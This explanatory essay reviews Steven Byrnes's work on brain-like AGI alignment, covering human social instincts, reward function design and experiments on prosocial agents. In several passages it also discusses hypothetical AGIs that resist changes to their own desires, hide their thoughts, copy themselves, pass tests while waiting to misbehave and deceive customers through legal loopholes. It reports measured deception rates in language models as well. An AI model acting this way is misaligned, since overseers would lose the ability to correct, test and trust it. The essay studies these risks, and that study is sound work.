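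People can get a weaker version of the reward by imagining that someone approves of them. Byrnes guesses that a typical person does this perhaps 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and says the result is what we call pride. When someone important praises one of his posts, he immediately wants to reread it. He now thinks that he is imagining that person reading and liking each paragraph.

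The same reward encourages people to flatter, to take credit for other people's work and to pretend they haven't seen a problem they might get blamed for. Powerful people end up surrounded by flatterers because they enjoy the praise and the people around them badly want to please them. A group can also come to care intensely about something almost arbitrary, because each member admires others who care about it.

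One commenter doubted that Approval Reward could explain why people punish others for breaking norms. The commenter argued that punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take it as a sign of honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes agreed and suggested that it began with ordinary quarrels. If two sisters want different dinners, each makes the other's evening worse, and they get angry. People learn that others get angry about things they dislike, and anger then becomes a way to show one's values. Byrnes did not explain exactly how a quarrel turns a sister into an enemy.

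Byrnes thinks sociopaths have very weak Sympathy and Approval Rewards because their arousal is low. He thinks their hunger and most other drives keep their normal strength because those drives don't depend on arousal in this way. If he is right, a small change to one multiplier can remove most of what makes a person considerate without affecting their intelligence.

### Why pessimists about AI sound so strange

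Byrnes and other pessimists expect a powerful AI to be ruthless. This sounds bizarre to most people, since neither people nor chatbots usually behave that way. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), Byrnes argues that people are different mainly because of Approval Reward.

One of the six intuitions Byrnes discusses is that it is normal for a person's values to change. He imagines an AGI that wants to cure cancer and would resist any change to that goal, because what it wants to want follows from what it wants. Byrnes thinks people judge their own desires largely by whether those they admire would approve of those desires. Admired people can't read minds, but a person's reward function can respond to that person's thoughts, so someone whose friends value open-mindedness can feel proud of changing their mind.

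People are also intuitively suspicious of anyone who coldly plans for distant results. Byrnes thinks people who save for three months to buy a car usually enjoy saving from the start, because they feel proud and tell their friends, even though they seem to be accepting discomfort now for a benefit later. If a plan's first step wins no approval, people look for a hidden motive. He says many assume that anyone who takes a high-paying job to give the money away really wants the money or the status.

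Byrnes also credits Approval Reward with making institutions work. If about 99% of people take pride in following norms and punishing those who break them, they have a good chance of containing the rest. AIs without this pride would need rules that worked even when the enforcers were looking for ways to cheat, and he thinks nobody knows how to write such rules. The other three intuitions are that our considered desires come from a different source than our urges, that being helpful and deferring to others are natural, and that treating people as tools is abnormal.

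On this account, optimists and pessimists disagree about whether future AI will have something like Approval Reward. Language models show signs of it because they imitate people. An RL agent would have it only if programmers wrote it into the reward function, which they don't yet know how to do. Byrnes thinks secretly rewarding a robot for visible obedience wouldn't be enough, because that reward would be behaviorist.

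This is a useful way to locate the disagreement, but it may rely too heavily on Approval Reward. Almost any selfless act can be attributed to an imagined audience. When a reader brought up people who feel guilty about things they are sure nobody will discover, Byrnes replied that a gut reaction can persist despite a contrary belief, just as someone might stay nervous about a spider sealed in a box. Another reader reported replacing their imagined audience with a fictional character and then beginning to feel proud of selfish acts. If that can happen, Approval Reward may not be very stable even in humans.

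### Evidence from babies, chicks and brain scans

Byrnes considers the innate detectors and learned predictors "rock-solid" parts of his account. He feels fairly good about the role of attention and the brief echoes, and calls the particular social circuits much more speculative, a ranking the evidence roughly supports.

In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues moved drawings past 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a face than a blank outline or the same features scrambled, though they had had almost no time to learn what a face looks like. Later studies found that newborns also prefer other patterns with more detail in the upper half, so the detector may be very crude, as Byrnes would expect, or may not be specific to faces.

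Experiments on chicks separate an innate preference from a learned one. A newly hatched chick will imprint on a moving object, learning to recognise and follow it. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and colleagues at Cambridge hatched chicks in the dark and showed some of them a rotating red box. Chicks that had seen the box later preferred it, but this preference largely disappeared if the researchers had destroyed a small region of the forebrain. Chicks with the same damage still tended to approach a stuffed hen. Undamaged chicks that had never seen a hen also developed this tendency, and a stuffed duck or polecat attracted them about as strongly, so they seem to have been responding to something as simple as a head and neck.

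This is good evidence that a crude innate preference can guide a separate learning system. Byrnes has sketched a similar mechanism for geese, in which a detector trains a predictor for a few hours after hatching and the predictor then stops learning. He says he knows very little about geese and hasn't read the literature deeply.

Brain scans show that some of the same regions become active when people feel pain and when they see someone else in pain. In 2004 Tania Singer and colleagues scanned 16 women while electrodes gave painful shocks either to them or to their partners, who sat beside the scanner. Two regions, the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, became more active in both cases. Areas that register where on the body pain occurs were active only when the women themselves were in pain.

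Activity in the same region doesn't prove that the same neurons are involved. In 2016 Anjali Krishnan and colleagues compared painful heat with pictures of injuries in 28 people. A pattern of brain activity that predicted how much pain people felt themselves predicted their response to the pictures no better than chance, and the pattern for the pictures likewise failed to predict their own pain. But in 2015 Markus Rütgen and colleagues tested 102 people and found that a fake painkiller reduced both their own pain and their empathy for another person's. This is stronger evidence of a shared process, because the researchers changed one response and the other changed with it.

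Singer's group also tested whether it matters who is suffering. In 2006 they had 32 people play a money game with actors who played either fairly or unfairly, then scanned the participants' brains while the actors received shocks. When an unfair player was in pain, men showed less of the empathy-related response and more activity in an area associated with reward. Women showed no such clear change. The result for men fits Byrnes's idea that the response to another person's feelings reverses for enemies. But the groups were small, and if everyone has the same circuit, it should presumably have produced the effect in women too.

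None of these scans can show a predictor switching off its learning for a fraction of a second. No one has identified the cells that Byrnes thinks represent friend and enemy, which he guesses are among hundreds of little-studied groups in the hypothalamus. Mouse research described by UCLA Health suggests another possibility, that comforting other adults grew out of the circuit for looking after the young. An animal with that circuit might help others in distress without needing to echo their feelings.

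### Could kindness come from ordinary learning?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special drive. He reasoned that an animal that learns its own pain is bad will naturally react to similar situations, including another animal's pain. Byrnes disputes this in *Against empathy-by-default*, arguing that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. The second column of the pain example, where the echo disappears, supports his reply. The reply wouldn't apply if the brain generalised in a way that further learning couldn't easily undo.

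Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, is a more developed alternative. A shard is a piece of learned decision-making that becomes active in situations like those where it led to reward before. Suppose a baby happens to reach for juice and tastes something sweet. The reward strengthens whatever led her to reach, and she eventually develops a juice shard that can influence her plans. On this view, human values are large collections of shards, and decisions reflect compromises among them.

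Turner started from the same puzzle as Byrnes. He argued that evolution probably couldn't write values such as caring about one's family directly into the brain, because genes can't locate learned ideas there. He concluded that complicated values grow out of fairly simple rewards. A toddler might learn to comfort her crying brother because the noise stops, her parents smile and he plays with her again. After thousands of such events, she could have a shard that makes her care about him for his own sake.

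Byrnes finds shard theory wrong or unsatisfying as an explanation of why people aren't ruthless. He thinks a desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward, so a woman who learned to be kind because it earned her smiles and favours should gradually stop being kind once she no longer needed them. Shard theorists can answer that a kind person's existing values affect what she does next, and that she will avoid becoming someone who enjoys cruelty. Both sides agree that the cortex learns from scratch and that innate circuits supply the rewards, but they disagree about how much those circuits have to detect about other people's feelings.

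Existing animal experiments don't settle this. In 2014 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats would free a trapped stranger of a familiar strain but usually not one of an unfamiliar strain. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped strangers of that strain but not of their own. Experience evidently determines whom a rat helps, but that is also consistent with Byrnes's view that animals learn who their friends are.

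A better test would check whether kindness lasts when it brings no smiles, favours or relief from noise. If it faded without those rewards, that would count against Byrnes. If it lasted, shard theorists would need to show that earlier learning was enough to sustain it. Byrnes doubts that psychology experiments can settle this, because he could explain most results either way. He would prefer to find the brainstem's face-detecting cells and trace where their signals go. If some of those signals reached cells that responded to another animal's feelings, and silencing those cells removed concern for others but left other learned habits alone, his theory would have strong support. If a thorough map of those connections showed only simple rewards for touch, warmth and company, shard theory would look much more likely.

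## Two proposals for giving brain-like AGI good motives

Byrnes has two plans for giving a brain-like AGI good motives. One is to give it a reward function modelled on human social instincts, and the other is to write a desire directly into its value function. The origin of human kindness matters only to the first. Both plans are meant for an emergency. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that a team already has a powerful and ruthless brain-like AGI in its lab and asks him what code to write. Other teams are at most a year or two behind, and every attempt to stop the technology has failed. He thinks this scenario would probably end in human extinction, and he is looking for plans that are "doomed" rather than "super-doomed".

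### Planting a desire

Byrnes explains the more direct plan in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023) by describing how someone might fall in love with the moon. A person she greatly admires tells her that the moon is wonderful, and from then on it seems good to her. She gazes at it, perhaps volunteers for a NASA flight, and would be horrified by a plan to blow it up. Brains attach valence to ideas even when calling them good makes little sense, as with the moon, which is neither an action nor a state of the world. Byrnes thinks future AGIs plausibly will too.

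As a simplification, Byrnes treats the valence of a thought as a weighted average of the valences of its parts. The thought of a moon poster includes the moon, so it takes on some of the moon's appeal. The thought of destroying the moon also includes the moon, but its valence is negative. Byrnes suggests that this is because the moon is present at the start of that thought and gone by the end, and the brain responds to the loss. He is unsure of the details.

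Developers could try to do the same to an AGI, with "human flourishing" in place of the moon. They would first train it until it understood the phrase, which it would need to do anyway to follow what people say. Before then, it would have no concept for them to edit. If they waited too long to edit its values, the AGI might already be hiding its thoughts or making backup copies of itself. Byrnes hopes there is a comfortable gap between these two points, which developers might widen by confining the AGI or by having it only observe and predict during the first stage of training.

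Researchers would then look for the neural activity that represents the concept, perhaps by showing the AGI videos and recording which of its neurons become active when someone says "human flourishing". These neurons might instead represent a person saying those words, or a person saying them in a video. To find out, researchers would have to study when else the neurons are active and what they connect to. The AGI would also need to understand that the real world is real and videos are not. Byrnes thinks this might require some training in a robot body, which could put a careful company behind its competitors.

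Next, developers would give the concept an extremely high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero. But an AGI that cared about nothing else might forget to recharge its batteries. In principle it could work out each time that a charged battery helps people flourish, but a real agent probably couldn't reason everything out from scratch. Byrnes would therefore let its ordinary learning attach some value to useful steps. The code wouldn't mark those steps as mere means, so the AGI might one day pursue them in ways that harm people. He is somewhat reassured that this kind of learning usually gives a means less value than its end, as in the cake example.

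Finally, developers would have to protect the new desire. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes suggests either switching off the process that updates the AGI's desires or changing it so that the new desire can't fade and no other desire can rival it.

Byrnes doesn't expect the AGI to cheat by making itself believe that everyone is flourishing. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't make herself believe the moon is a paper circle taped to her ceiling, because she would judge that plan by her current love of the real moon.

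"Human flourishing" is only an example, and an AGI devoted to it might prevent people from changing themselves into something that no longer fitted its idea of a human. Byrnes considered two alternatives. One was coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. He rejected it because he has no idea what it would look like in practice, so he doubts that an AGI could recognise it. The other was the idea "I am being helpful". To find the pattern for that idea, researchers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, but they couldn't judge its sincerity from its behaviour, because an AGI with bad motives might act just as helpfully.

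In 2023, Byrnes had no strong reason to think the plan would work or that it would fail. That made him more optimistic than Nate Soares, who, as Byrnes understood him, saw at least a 90% chance of getting nowhere near the intended goal. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) was more favourable and described the plan as one of two that seemed especially specific and practical. Byrnes has since become more pessimistic. He dislikes how badly the plan fits an AGI that keeps learning, and it unnerves him that no person or animal has ever had motives like these.

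### Building in social instincts

The case for the other plan is that at least a few humans turn out wise and kind, so some combination of innate drives and experience can produce good motives in an agent that learns from reward. Byrnes adds that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs presumably can too, and if humans can't, we are doomed whatever we do.

This shows that good motives are possible, but not that programmers could produce them reliably, since even tyrants have social instincts. If a company made a million copies of one AGI, every copy would share any flaw in its character, whereas people's flaws vary and partly counteract each other.

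Byrnes would adapt human instincts for the AGI, keeping Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but leaving out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick fights. Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous, because an AGI that wanted only to maximise pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes expects Approval Reward to counter this by making the AGI take pride in being honest and in respecting what people want.

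He thinks honesty is essential. If people ask an AGI how to make superintelligence safe, and it only wants its answer to please them, it will look for the most convincing plan rather than one that works. Experts already disagree about this subject, so some of them must find incorrect plans convincing.

The AGI would also have to care about the right things. The concern people learn from their innate detectors can extend to too many things or too few, and the same could happen to an AGI. It might become as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears instead of people. People's concern for others also changes with that of their friends, so someone may treat bees as little machines until their friends start caring about bees.

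At the end of 2025, in *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes wrote that his biggest worry was that social instincts may have good effects only under human conditions. The agent might always need to run at human speed and live in a human society where nobody has overwhelming power, and he doubts that anyone could provide those conditions. An AGI that thought a thousand times faster than people, for example, would experience nearly three years between asking someone a question on Monday and hearing the answer on Tuesday.

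In the 2026 notes, Byrnes debates the question with himself, as a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues that people behave well largely because they want prestige and might get caught. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence might never imagine this, because it could think of lies that nobody could detect. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more.

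The optimist answers that people can also take pride in how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character. The optimist also thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble during 30 years of great power. If human pride needs occasional contact with reality to keep it from becoming distorted, programmers might find the setting that creates this need and change it in an AGI.

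The pessimist doubts that such a setting exists. Lee is also a weak example, because he governed among colleagues, voters and foreign governments who could oppose him. A superintelligence might have nobody able to oppose it, and no human has ever been in that position.

### Too much sculpting or too little

Byrnes realised during 2025 that his two plans are points on one spectrum. He distinguishes learning facts, such as that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, from acquiring desires, as when someone tries a new activity and loves it. An AGI has to keep learning facts to be useful, but programmers could limit how much its reward function continues to reshape, or "sculpt", its desires.

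An AGI's desires can fit its reward function too closely or too loosely. Byrnes calls the first problem over-sculpting, where the fit is so close that the agent exploits every flaw in the reward function. The second is under-sculpting, where the reward function stops shaping the agent's desires too early, and its later desires depend on accidents of its history and on how it interprets new situations. Both problems can be illustrated by a boat heading for a harbour at night, with a beacon on the rocks beside the entrance. The boat's course represents the AGI's desires, the beacon represents the reward function, and the harbour is what the programmers want. Steering for the beacon brings the boat closer to the harbour at first, but the crew will hit the rocks if they steer for it all the way in, and currents may carry them anywhere if they stop steering too early.

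Planting a desire and then blocking further changes is at the under-sculpting end, while ordinary RL with a simple reward function is at the over-sculpting end. An agent can suffer from both problems at once, so there may be no right moment for programmers to stop the changes. For example, the agent might have learned to exploit one flaw in its reward function before it had properly learned some other desire. Byrnes thinks stopping all changes at a fixed time is too crude, and he sees more promise in blocking certain changes in certain situations.

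Human instincts may already do this. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being called Omega, who offers him a button every day and promises that nobody will ever know whether he pressed it. On the first day, the button puts a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and protects 100,000 people from HIV. By the tenth, it vaporises a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and gets his spouse a small bubble tea. He would press the first button and refuse the tenth. An AI with a behaviorist reward function might learn from a similar series of temptations that it gets rewarded for misbehaving when it isn't caught.

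The difference, he says, is that he feels bad when he thinks about the aliens suffering, even though he will never see them. His brain learned to recognise other people's feelings when people were present, and it doesn't unlearn this when they are absent. This partly explains why a reward that depends on thoughts might succeed where one that depends on behaviour fails, a question his argument about scheming had left open. The explanation is incomplete because a curiosity reward also depends on what an agent is thinking, and Byrnes believes it makes misalignment worse.

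Like the AGI that wanted to cure cancer, an AGI with any long project might resist changes to its own desires, perhaps by editing its own learning rates. Programmers would welcome this if its desires were good, but bad desires might then be impossible to correct. Byrnes considers this resistance a strong tendency but not a certainty, because people are often happy with how their desires have changed over the decades.

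### When an old desire meets a new idea

Even if programmers froze an AGI's desires, the meaning of those desires could still change. Its idea of human flourishing would combine things that usually went together in its training, perhaps including health, pleasure, freedom and having a human body. As it learned and invented more, it would find ways to provide some of these without the others. It would then have to decide what its old desire meant, a problem that alignment researchers call concept extrapolation, and the plan gives programmers no control over that decision.

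The same would happen to a desire to obey the law. Suppose an AGI running a company judges a plan's lawfulness by two features, whether written rules allow it and whether it respects what those rules are meant to protect. Each feature counts as +1 or −1, multiplied by a weight, and the two weights add up to 10. Throughout the AGI's training, the two features always had the same value.

After two years of learning about people, it works out what to say to get almost any customer to sign a contract. No lawmaker foresaw this, so no rule forbids it. But contract law is supposed to protect free agreement, and these customers aren't really choosing. The expected profit adds 3 to the value of the plan.

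| Plan | Rules 6, purpose 4 | Rules 3, purpose 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lawful act, before profit | +10 | +10 |
| Ordinary crime, before profit | −10 | −10 |
| New sales method, with profit | 6 − 4 + 3 = +5 | 3 − 7 + 3 = −1 |

Developers who tested both versions on familiar cases would have seen no difference. If they had frozen the AGI's desires, an accident of its training would now determine whether it deceived its customers.

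Continued updating could make things worse. Suppose the version in the middle column uses the method and gets a reward of 10 when it expected 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on written rules rises to 6.5 and the weight on their purpose falls to 3.5, so the method is now worth 6. The AGI still obeys every written rule, but it has become more willing to look for loopholes. Lawmakers could ban the method once they understood it, but by then the AGI might have used it on them or found several more.

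A decent salesperson would probably imagine a customer finding out and feel ashamed. She has never faced this situation either, but her social instincts react as soon as she thinks of it. This is an advantage of leaving the reward function running. But it works only if she can still picture the customer finding out, and an AGI's reward function would also have to resist every attempt to game it for as long as it ran. At the end of 2025, Byrnes said he was still quite confused about this problem and might have to go back to the foundations of ethics to make progress.

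### A field of reward function design

Byrnes thinks too few people are working on what to put in the reward function. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he guesses that a typical 300-page RL textbook spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees a similar imbalance in the neuroscience that AI researchers follow, where most of the effort goes into how the brain learns from rewards and very little into what it finds rewarding.

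In practice, even a penalty for lying punishes only the lies that are caught. The field's main question is whether any reward function would make an AGI care about people for their own sake, and Byrnes would also like to know if none would.

His companion post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), offers five concepts to start with: behaviorist rewards, the difference between specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, the two kinds of bad sculpting, what a desire is about, and where learning enters the system.

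Byrnes calls a desire consequentialist if it concerns only how the world eventually turns out. In an old example he uses, a diner repeatedly pays a cent to swap his pineapple pizza for mushroom, then another cent to swap it back. This wastes his money if he only wants the right pizza, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. An AGI could likewise care about what happens along the way. Byrnes has sketched one that scores each plan on how many paperclips there will eventually be and on whether humans will remain in control, then combines the scores. Seizing power now and giving it back later wouldn't satisfy the second criterion. Human pride often works this way too, since someone can be proud of acting honestly whatever the outcome.

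The other concept is generalisation "upstream" of the reward. If a reward function penalised only the sight of a spider, an agent could avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. Byrnes thinks that in the human brain, learned predictors feed into the reward function, so believing that a spider is nearby keeps feeling bad even with closed eyes. In most RL systems, only the value function generalises, and it eventually learns that an unseen spider brings no penalty.

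Some research on reward design already exists. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) describes how experts usually write reward functions by ad hoc trial and error, because a reward given only for final success can be hard to learn from. In a discussion of his proposal, Byrnes counted curiosity, extra rewards for intermediate steps and inverse RL, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, as parts of reward design. He distinguished reward design from deciding what an AGI should want. If programmers could write the right motive perfectly in code, he argued, they could put it directly into the planner and wouldn't need a reward function.

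Byrnes made some progress in 2026 on working out what an AGI with human-like drives might take pride in. A child might be proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses because the cool older children admire that, or because she loves the films and loving them has become part of how she sees herself. Byrnes thinks the second kind of pride makes many "nerds", himself included, want to find out the truth and tell others.

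He tentatively favours building this into a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" that would help people work out what to do next. Such an AGI might depend less on an approving audience, which would partly address his worry about power. But he says the idea needs much more scrutiny, and a love of truth doesn't guarantee kindness. He also says the plan must be possible to code, help the world withstand misaligned superintelligences, and seem reasonable enough for people to follow.

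At the end of 2025 he called both plans a "hacky mess", with problems that might have no solution, and said he disliked the whole range of plans between them. By 2026 he was much more pessimistic about planting a desire than about using social instincts. His doubts about both plans seem fair, because each still lacks an essential part. Nobody knows how a planted desire would survive new ideas, or what would keep social instincts working as intended in an agent that has nothing to fear from anyone.

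### Can an AI with alien motives be safe?

A less demanding goal might avoid some of these problems. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI's motives can be very strange as long as it follows instructions safely. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that today's training methods produce a mix of alien drives that would be catastrophic in a more powerful AI. Carlsmith, who wrote the essay before joining Anthropic, agrees that such drives would be disastrous in an AI that pursued long-term goals as hard as it could, but he says developers don't need to build that kind of AI.

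He thinks the most important thing is for the AI to turn down opportunities to go rogue, such as a chance to escape or seize power. It could do this because it objects to such actions in themselves, without sharing any human vision of the future. Its reasons needn't resemble a person's, as long as they produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. Image classifiers, similarly, make mistakes no human would make, yet they can be reliable enough to use even on unfamiliar images.

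Carlsmith focuses mainly on AIs of intermediate ability, which could help make their successors safe. He admits that an AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its scruples don't quite rule out, and that alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new situations. He also thinks that relying on strange drives to restrain an AI smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

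His argument helps Byrnes in one respect, because a planted aversion to seizing power wouldn't have to match the human idea perfectly, as long as it covered the opportunities that arose. Byrnes's paperclip design also relies on a desire about actions as well as results. But developers would still have to find the AGI's idea of itself sincerely refusing power, and again tell real sincerity from a good imitation.

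Carlsmith is also optimistic because current AI systems behave well in situations they weren't trained for. Byrnes thinks language models behave well largely because they imitate people, which a brain-like AGI would not do. If it learned to refuse requests from ordinary rewards instead, it might refuse only when somebody could catch it complying.

Carlsmith's argument also holds only if the AI's refusals last. A brain-like AGI would keep changing after its tests, and it would invent options that no tester had thought of. If, for illustration, each month of learning had a 1% chance of destroying its aversion to seizing power, the chance of the aversion surviving five years would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

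Developers could test the AGI every month and restore an earlier version if it failed. Each test would then have to predict only the next month's behaviour, which is much easier. This could work well while the AGI could not recognise the tests or prevent the restoration. Once it could do either, it might pass every test while waiting for a chance to misbehave.

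## Experiments with built-in drives in AI systems

Nobody can test Byrnes's plans on a brain-like AGI, because none exists. The closest experiments use small simulated agents whose rewards include another agent's welfare, and language models trained to represent other people more like they represent themselves. These experiments test separate parts of his theory, under much easier conditions than the ones he worries about.

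### Agents that share each other's hunger

When two capuchin monkeys sit on opposite sides of a mesh and only one can reach food, that monkey often shares it. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated this with two agents. The Possessor controls the food, and the Partner can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step. The Possessor can eat, which restores its own energy, or pass the food, which restores the Partner's. The game ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

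The rewards imitate homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps something like its energy or temperature within a healthy range. If D measures how badly an agent needs food, its reward at each step is

r = β(D before − D after)

where β sets the scale. D is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. In some versions the researchers coupled the agents, so that the Possessor's need became

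D = D of Possessor + 0.5 × D of Partner

Suppose the Possessor is full, the Partner is hungry and β is 1. Eating gives the Possessor a reward of 0. Passing the food carries a 10% risk of going hungry, which reduces its reward by 0.29 on average, so without coupling the Possessor should always eat. With coupling, it also receives half of the Partner's relief, which adds 1.47 and brings the average reward for passing to 1.18.

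Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor, running each 20 times. One could observe the Partner's energy, one had coupled needs, one had both features and one had neither. Only the two with coupled needs learned to keep both agents going. Of these, the one that couldn't observe the Partner's energy passed food often, just in case, while the one that could passed it more selectively, when the Partner was hungry. Coupling had the same effect in a five-square corridor, where the Possessor had to carry the food to the Partner, and in an open field, where an accident could leave either agent unable to move until the other fed it.

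The failure of observation alone follows almost directly from the reward function. Nothing in that agent's reward depended on the Partner, and the researchers had shown before running the simulation that eating was always its best move. The agent lost little reward even when the game ended, because a full agent earns nothing more by staying full. The experiment still illustrates Byrnes's point that a system can know what others feel without caring.

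A further experiment is closer to his theory. Instead of reading the Partner's energy directly, the Possessor saw only the Partner's "expression", five numbers that depended on that energy. Both agents produced expressions in the same way, so the Possessor could train a decoder to estimate its own energy from its own expression, then apply it to the Partner's. In the corridor, the pair lasted about 2,800 steps in the best version, but only about 350 when the Possessor could estimate the Partner's energy and didn't share its need. In some versions where the Possessor did share the need, the decoder kept its random starting weights, so its estimates of the Partner's energy were consistent but arbitrary. These pairs still lasted between 1,100 and 1,650 steps on average, which the researchers couldn't fully explain.

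The decoder learned only from the Possessor's own body, so the Partner's feelings never retrained it. Byrnes proposes something similar to explain why Ana's echo of Zoe's feelings doesn't fade. But the programmers solved the hardest parts themselves by telling the Possessor which signals came from the Partner and fixing its concern at 0.5. A human brain would have to work out who is present and whether they are a friend.

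These agents are also a long way from brain-like AGI. They learned by a standard RL method without a world model, so they didn't plan. They also had no way to deceive anyone. In the first experiments the reward depended only on the state of two bodies, which makes it behaviorist in Byrnes's sense. A much more capable agent with that reward might lock the Partner up to keep it safely fed. If its reward depended on the Partner's expression, it might find a way to change the expression instead.

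### Understanding others and caring about them

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap in another kind of agent. Active inference agents choose actions that they expect to lead to the observations they prefer. A fixed number, λ, set how much concern each agent had for the other. Agents that learned a better model of the other agent cooperated slightly more if they were already close to cooperating, but those with little concern still didn't cooperate reliably. The researchers compare this to "dark" empathy, in which people may use their understanding of others to manipulate them.

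They suggest letting λ change with experience, so that concern could develop through the agents' interactions. That would be more like human friendship, but an agent could also lose its concern. Byrnes's problem of over-sculpting could then apply to λ.

Researchers are also trying other social rewards. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) uses a guilt-like signal to shape the rewards of several agents learning together. Guilt is closer to Approval Reward than shared hunger is, because people often feel guilty about how others would judge them. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) looks for cooperation among agents that can't observe each other's rewards.

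Anyone adding a social reward needs to check that it changes what the agent should do. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding a reward of the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

never changes which behaviour is best, whatever score Φ gives to each situation. Such a reward can help an agent learn faster, but if the best plan was selfish before, it still is.

### Training a language model to treat Bob as itself

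AE Studio tried to change how a model represents other people without giving it a new reward. For *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one prompt, the model plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to him. They then trained the model, without any examples of honest answers, to make its internal activity at one layer more similar for the two prompts. It took about 65 minutes on one graphics processor to train all three models five times each.

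The test used a story in which the model was in a house with Bob, a burglar. In the story, the model wanted to steal an expensive object, and Bob asked which room it was in. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive if the model sent Bob to the room with the cheap object. They tested each trained model on 250 versions of the story, with objects and rooms that hadn't appeared in training. They also measured general ability with MT-Bench, a set of chat tasks scored out of 10.

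| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after | Ability before | Ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 7.26 | 7.30 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81 | 8.40 |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96 | 8.50 |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The training carried over to some new stories. In a treasure hunt, deception fell from about 100% to zero in the two larger models but stayed at 99.7% in Mistral. In a story about escaping from a locked room, deception fell to 59% in Mistral and below 7% in the others. The models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When asked where Bob thought an object was, two of them always answered correctly, and CalmeRys was right 95% of the time.

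These effects are large for a method that needs so few resources, but it is less clear what the models learned. They may have learned to recommend to Bob whatever they would choose for themselves, which is honest advice when both want the same object. A better test would give Bob and the model's character different needs, for example by having Bob ask which medicine to take when the two have different illnesses. The researchers also compared their method only with a request for honesty, so ordinary training on honest answers might have worked just as well.

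The link between overlap and honesty is weakest in Gemma. Its deception rate fell by more than 90 percentage points, but the measure of overlap used for the other two models didn't change. The researchers then checked a different set of layers and found more overlap there. Mistral's initial deception rate also seems sensitive to the set-up, since the abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* on the NeurIPS website gives a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%. No independent group seems to have published a replication.

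Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method on a simple RL agent that was rewarded for deceiving another. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and a red agent didn't, so red followed blue. Blue earned a reward when red was near the false landmark, and learned to lead it there before going to the goal. The researchers then trained blue to have similar internal activity whether red was nearby or out of sight, while keeping its movements close to its earlier ones. Blue was still rewarded for luring red to the false landmark, but it behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

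This is the only experiment here in which an agent had learned to deceive for reward and then largely stopped. But an agent that responds the same way whether or not red is nearby may just be ignoring red. Ignoring red is enough for honesty in this game, where blue only has to go straight to the goal, but it would be harmful in a game where red needed help.

A brain-like AGI would have to keep its new habits through years of further learning, unlike the language models and the blue agent. Learning from reward could gradually remove the overlap, just as it would remove Ana's echo of Zoe's feelings if nothing protected it. Byrnes's theory includes a mechanism to prevent this, which overlap training lacks. An agent able to reflect on its own goals might also decide to reverse the training.

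### The aintelope project

The aintelope project set out to test Byrnes's ideas more directly. Three people from the effective altruism community in Hamburg launched it in 2022 with the post *Brain-like AGI project “aintelope”*, in response to his call for researchers to reverse-engineer human social instincts. They had a list of more than 60 candidate instincts to try in simulated agents. Ideally, they wrote, the agents would behave as if they valued altruism or honesty.

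Gunnar Zarncke, one of the founders, became managing director. According to *aintelope project update*, written in early 2024, everyone worked as a volunteer until September 2023, when a Foresight Institute grant paid two members for six months. The team built a simulated savanna, experimented with agents that had several instincts at once, and wrote a policy on handling information that might be dangerous to publish. The update describes no agent that became altruistic or honest, but the team spent much of its time building the tools for a test, so this isn't evidence against Byrnes's theory.

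Roland Pihlakas, who joined in 2023, developed a set of benchmarks with some funding through aintelope. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024), he argues that many AI tests reward agents for getting as much of something as possible, whereas animals need enough food and water but suffer from too much. He put agents in a small grid containing food, drink and other things. An ideal agent would keep each need within a healthy range and let others eat.

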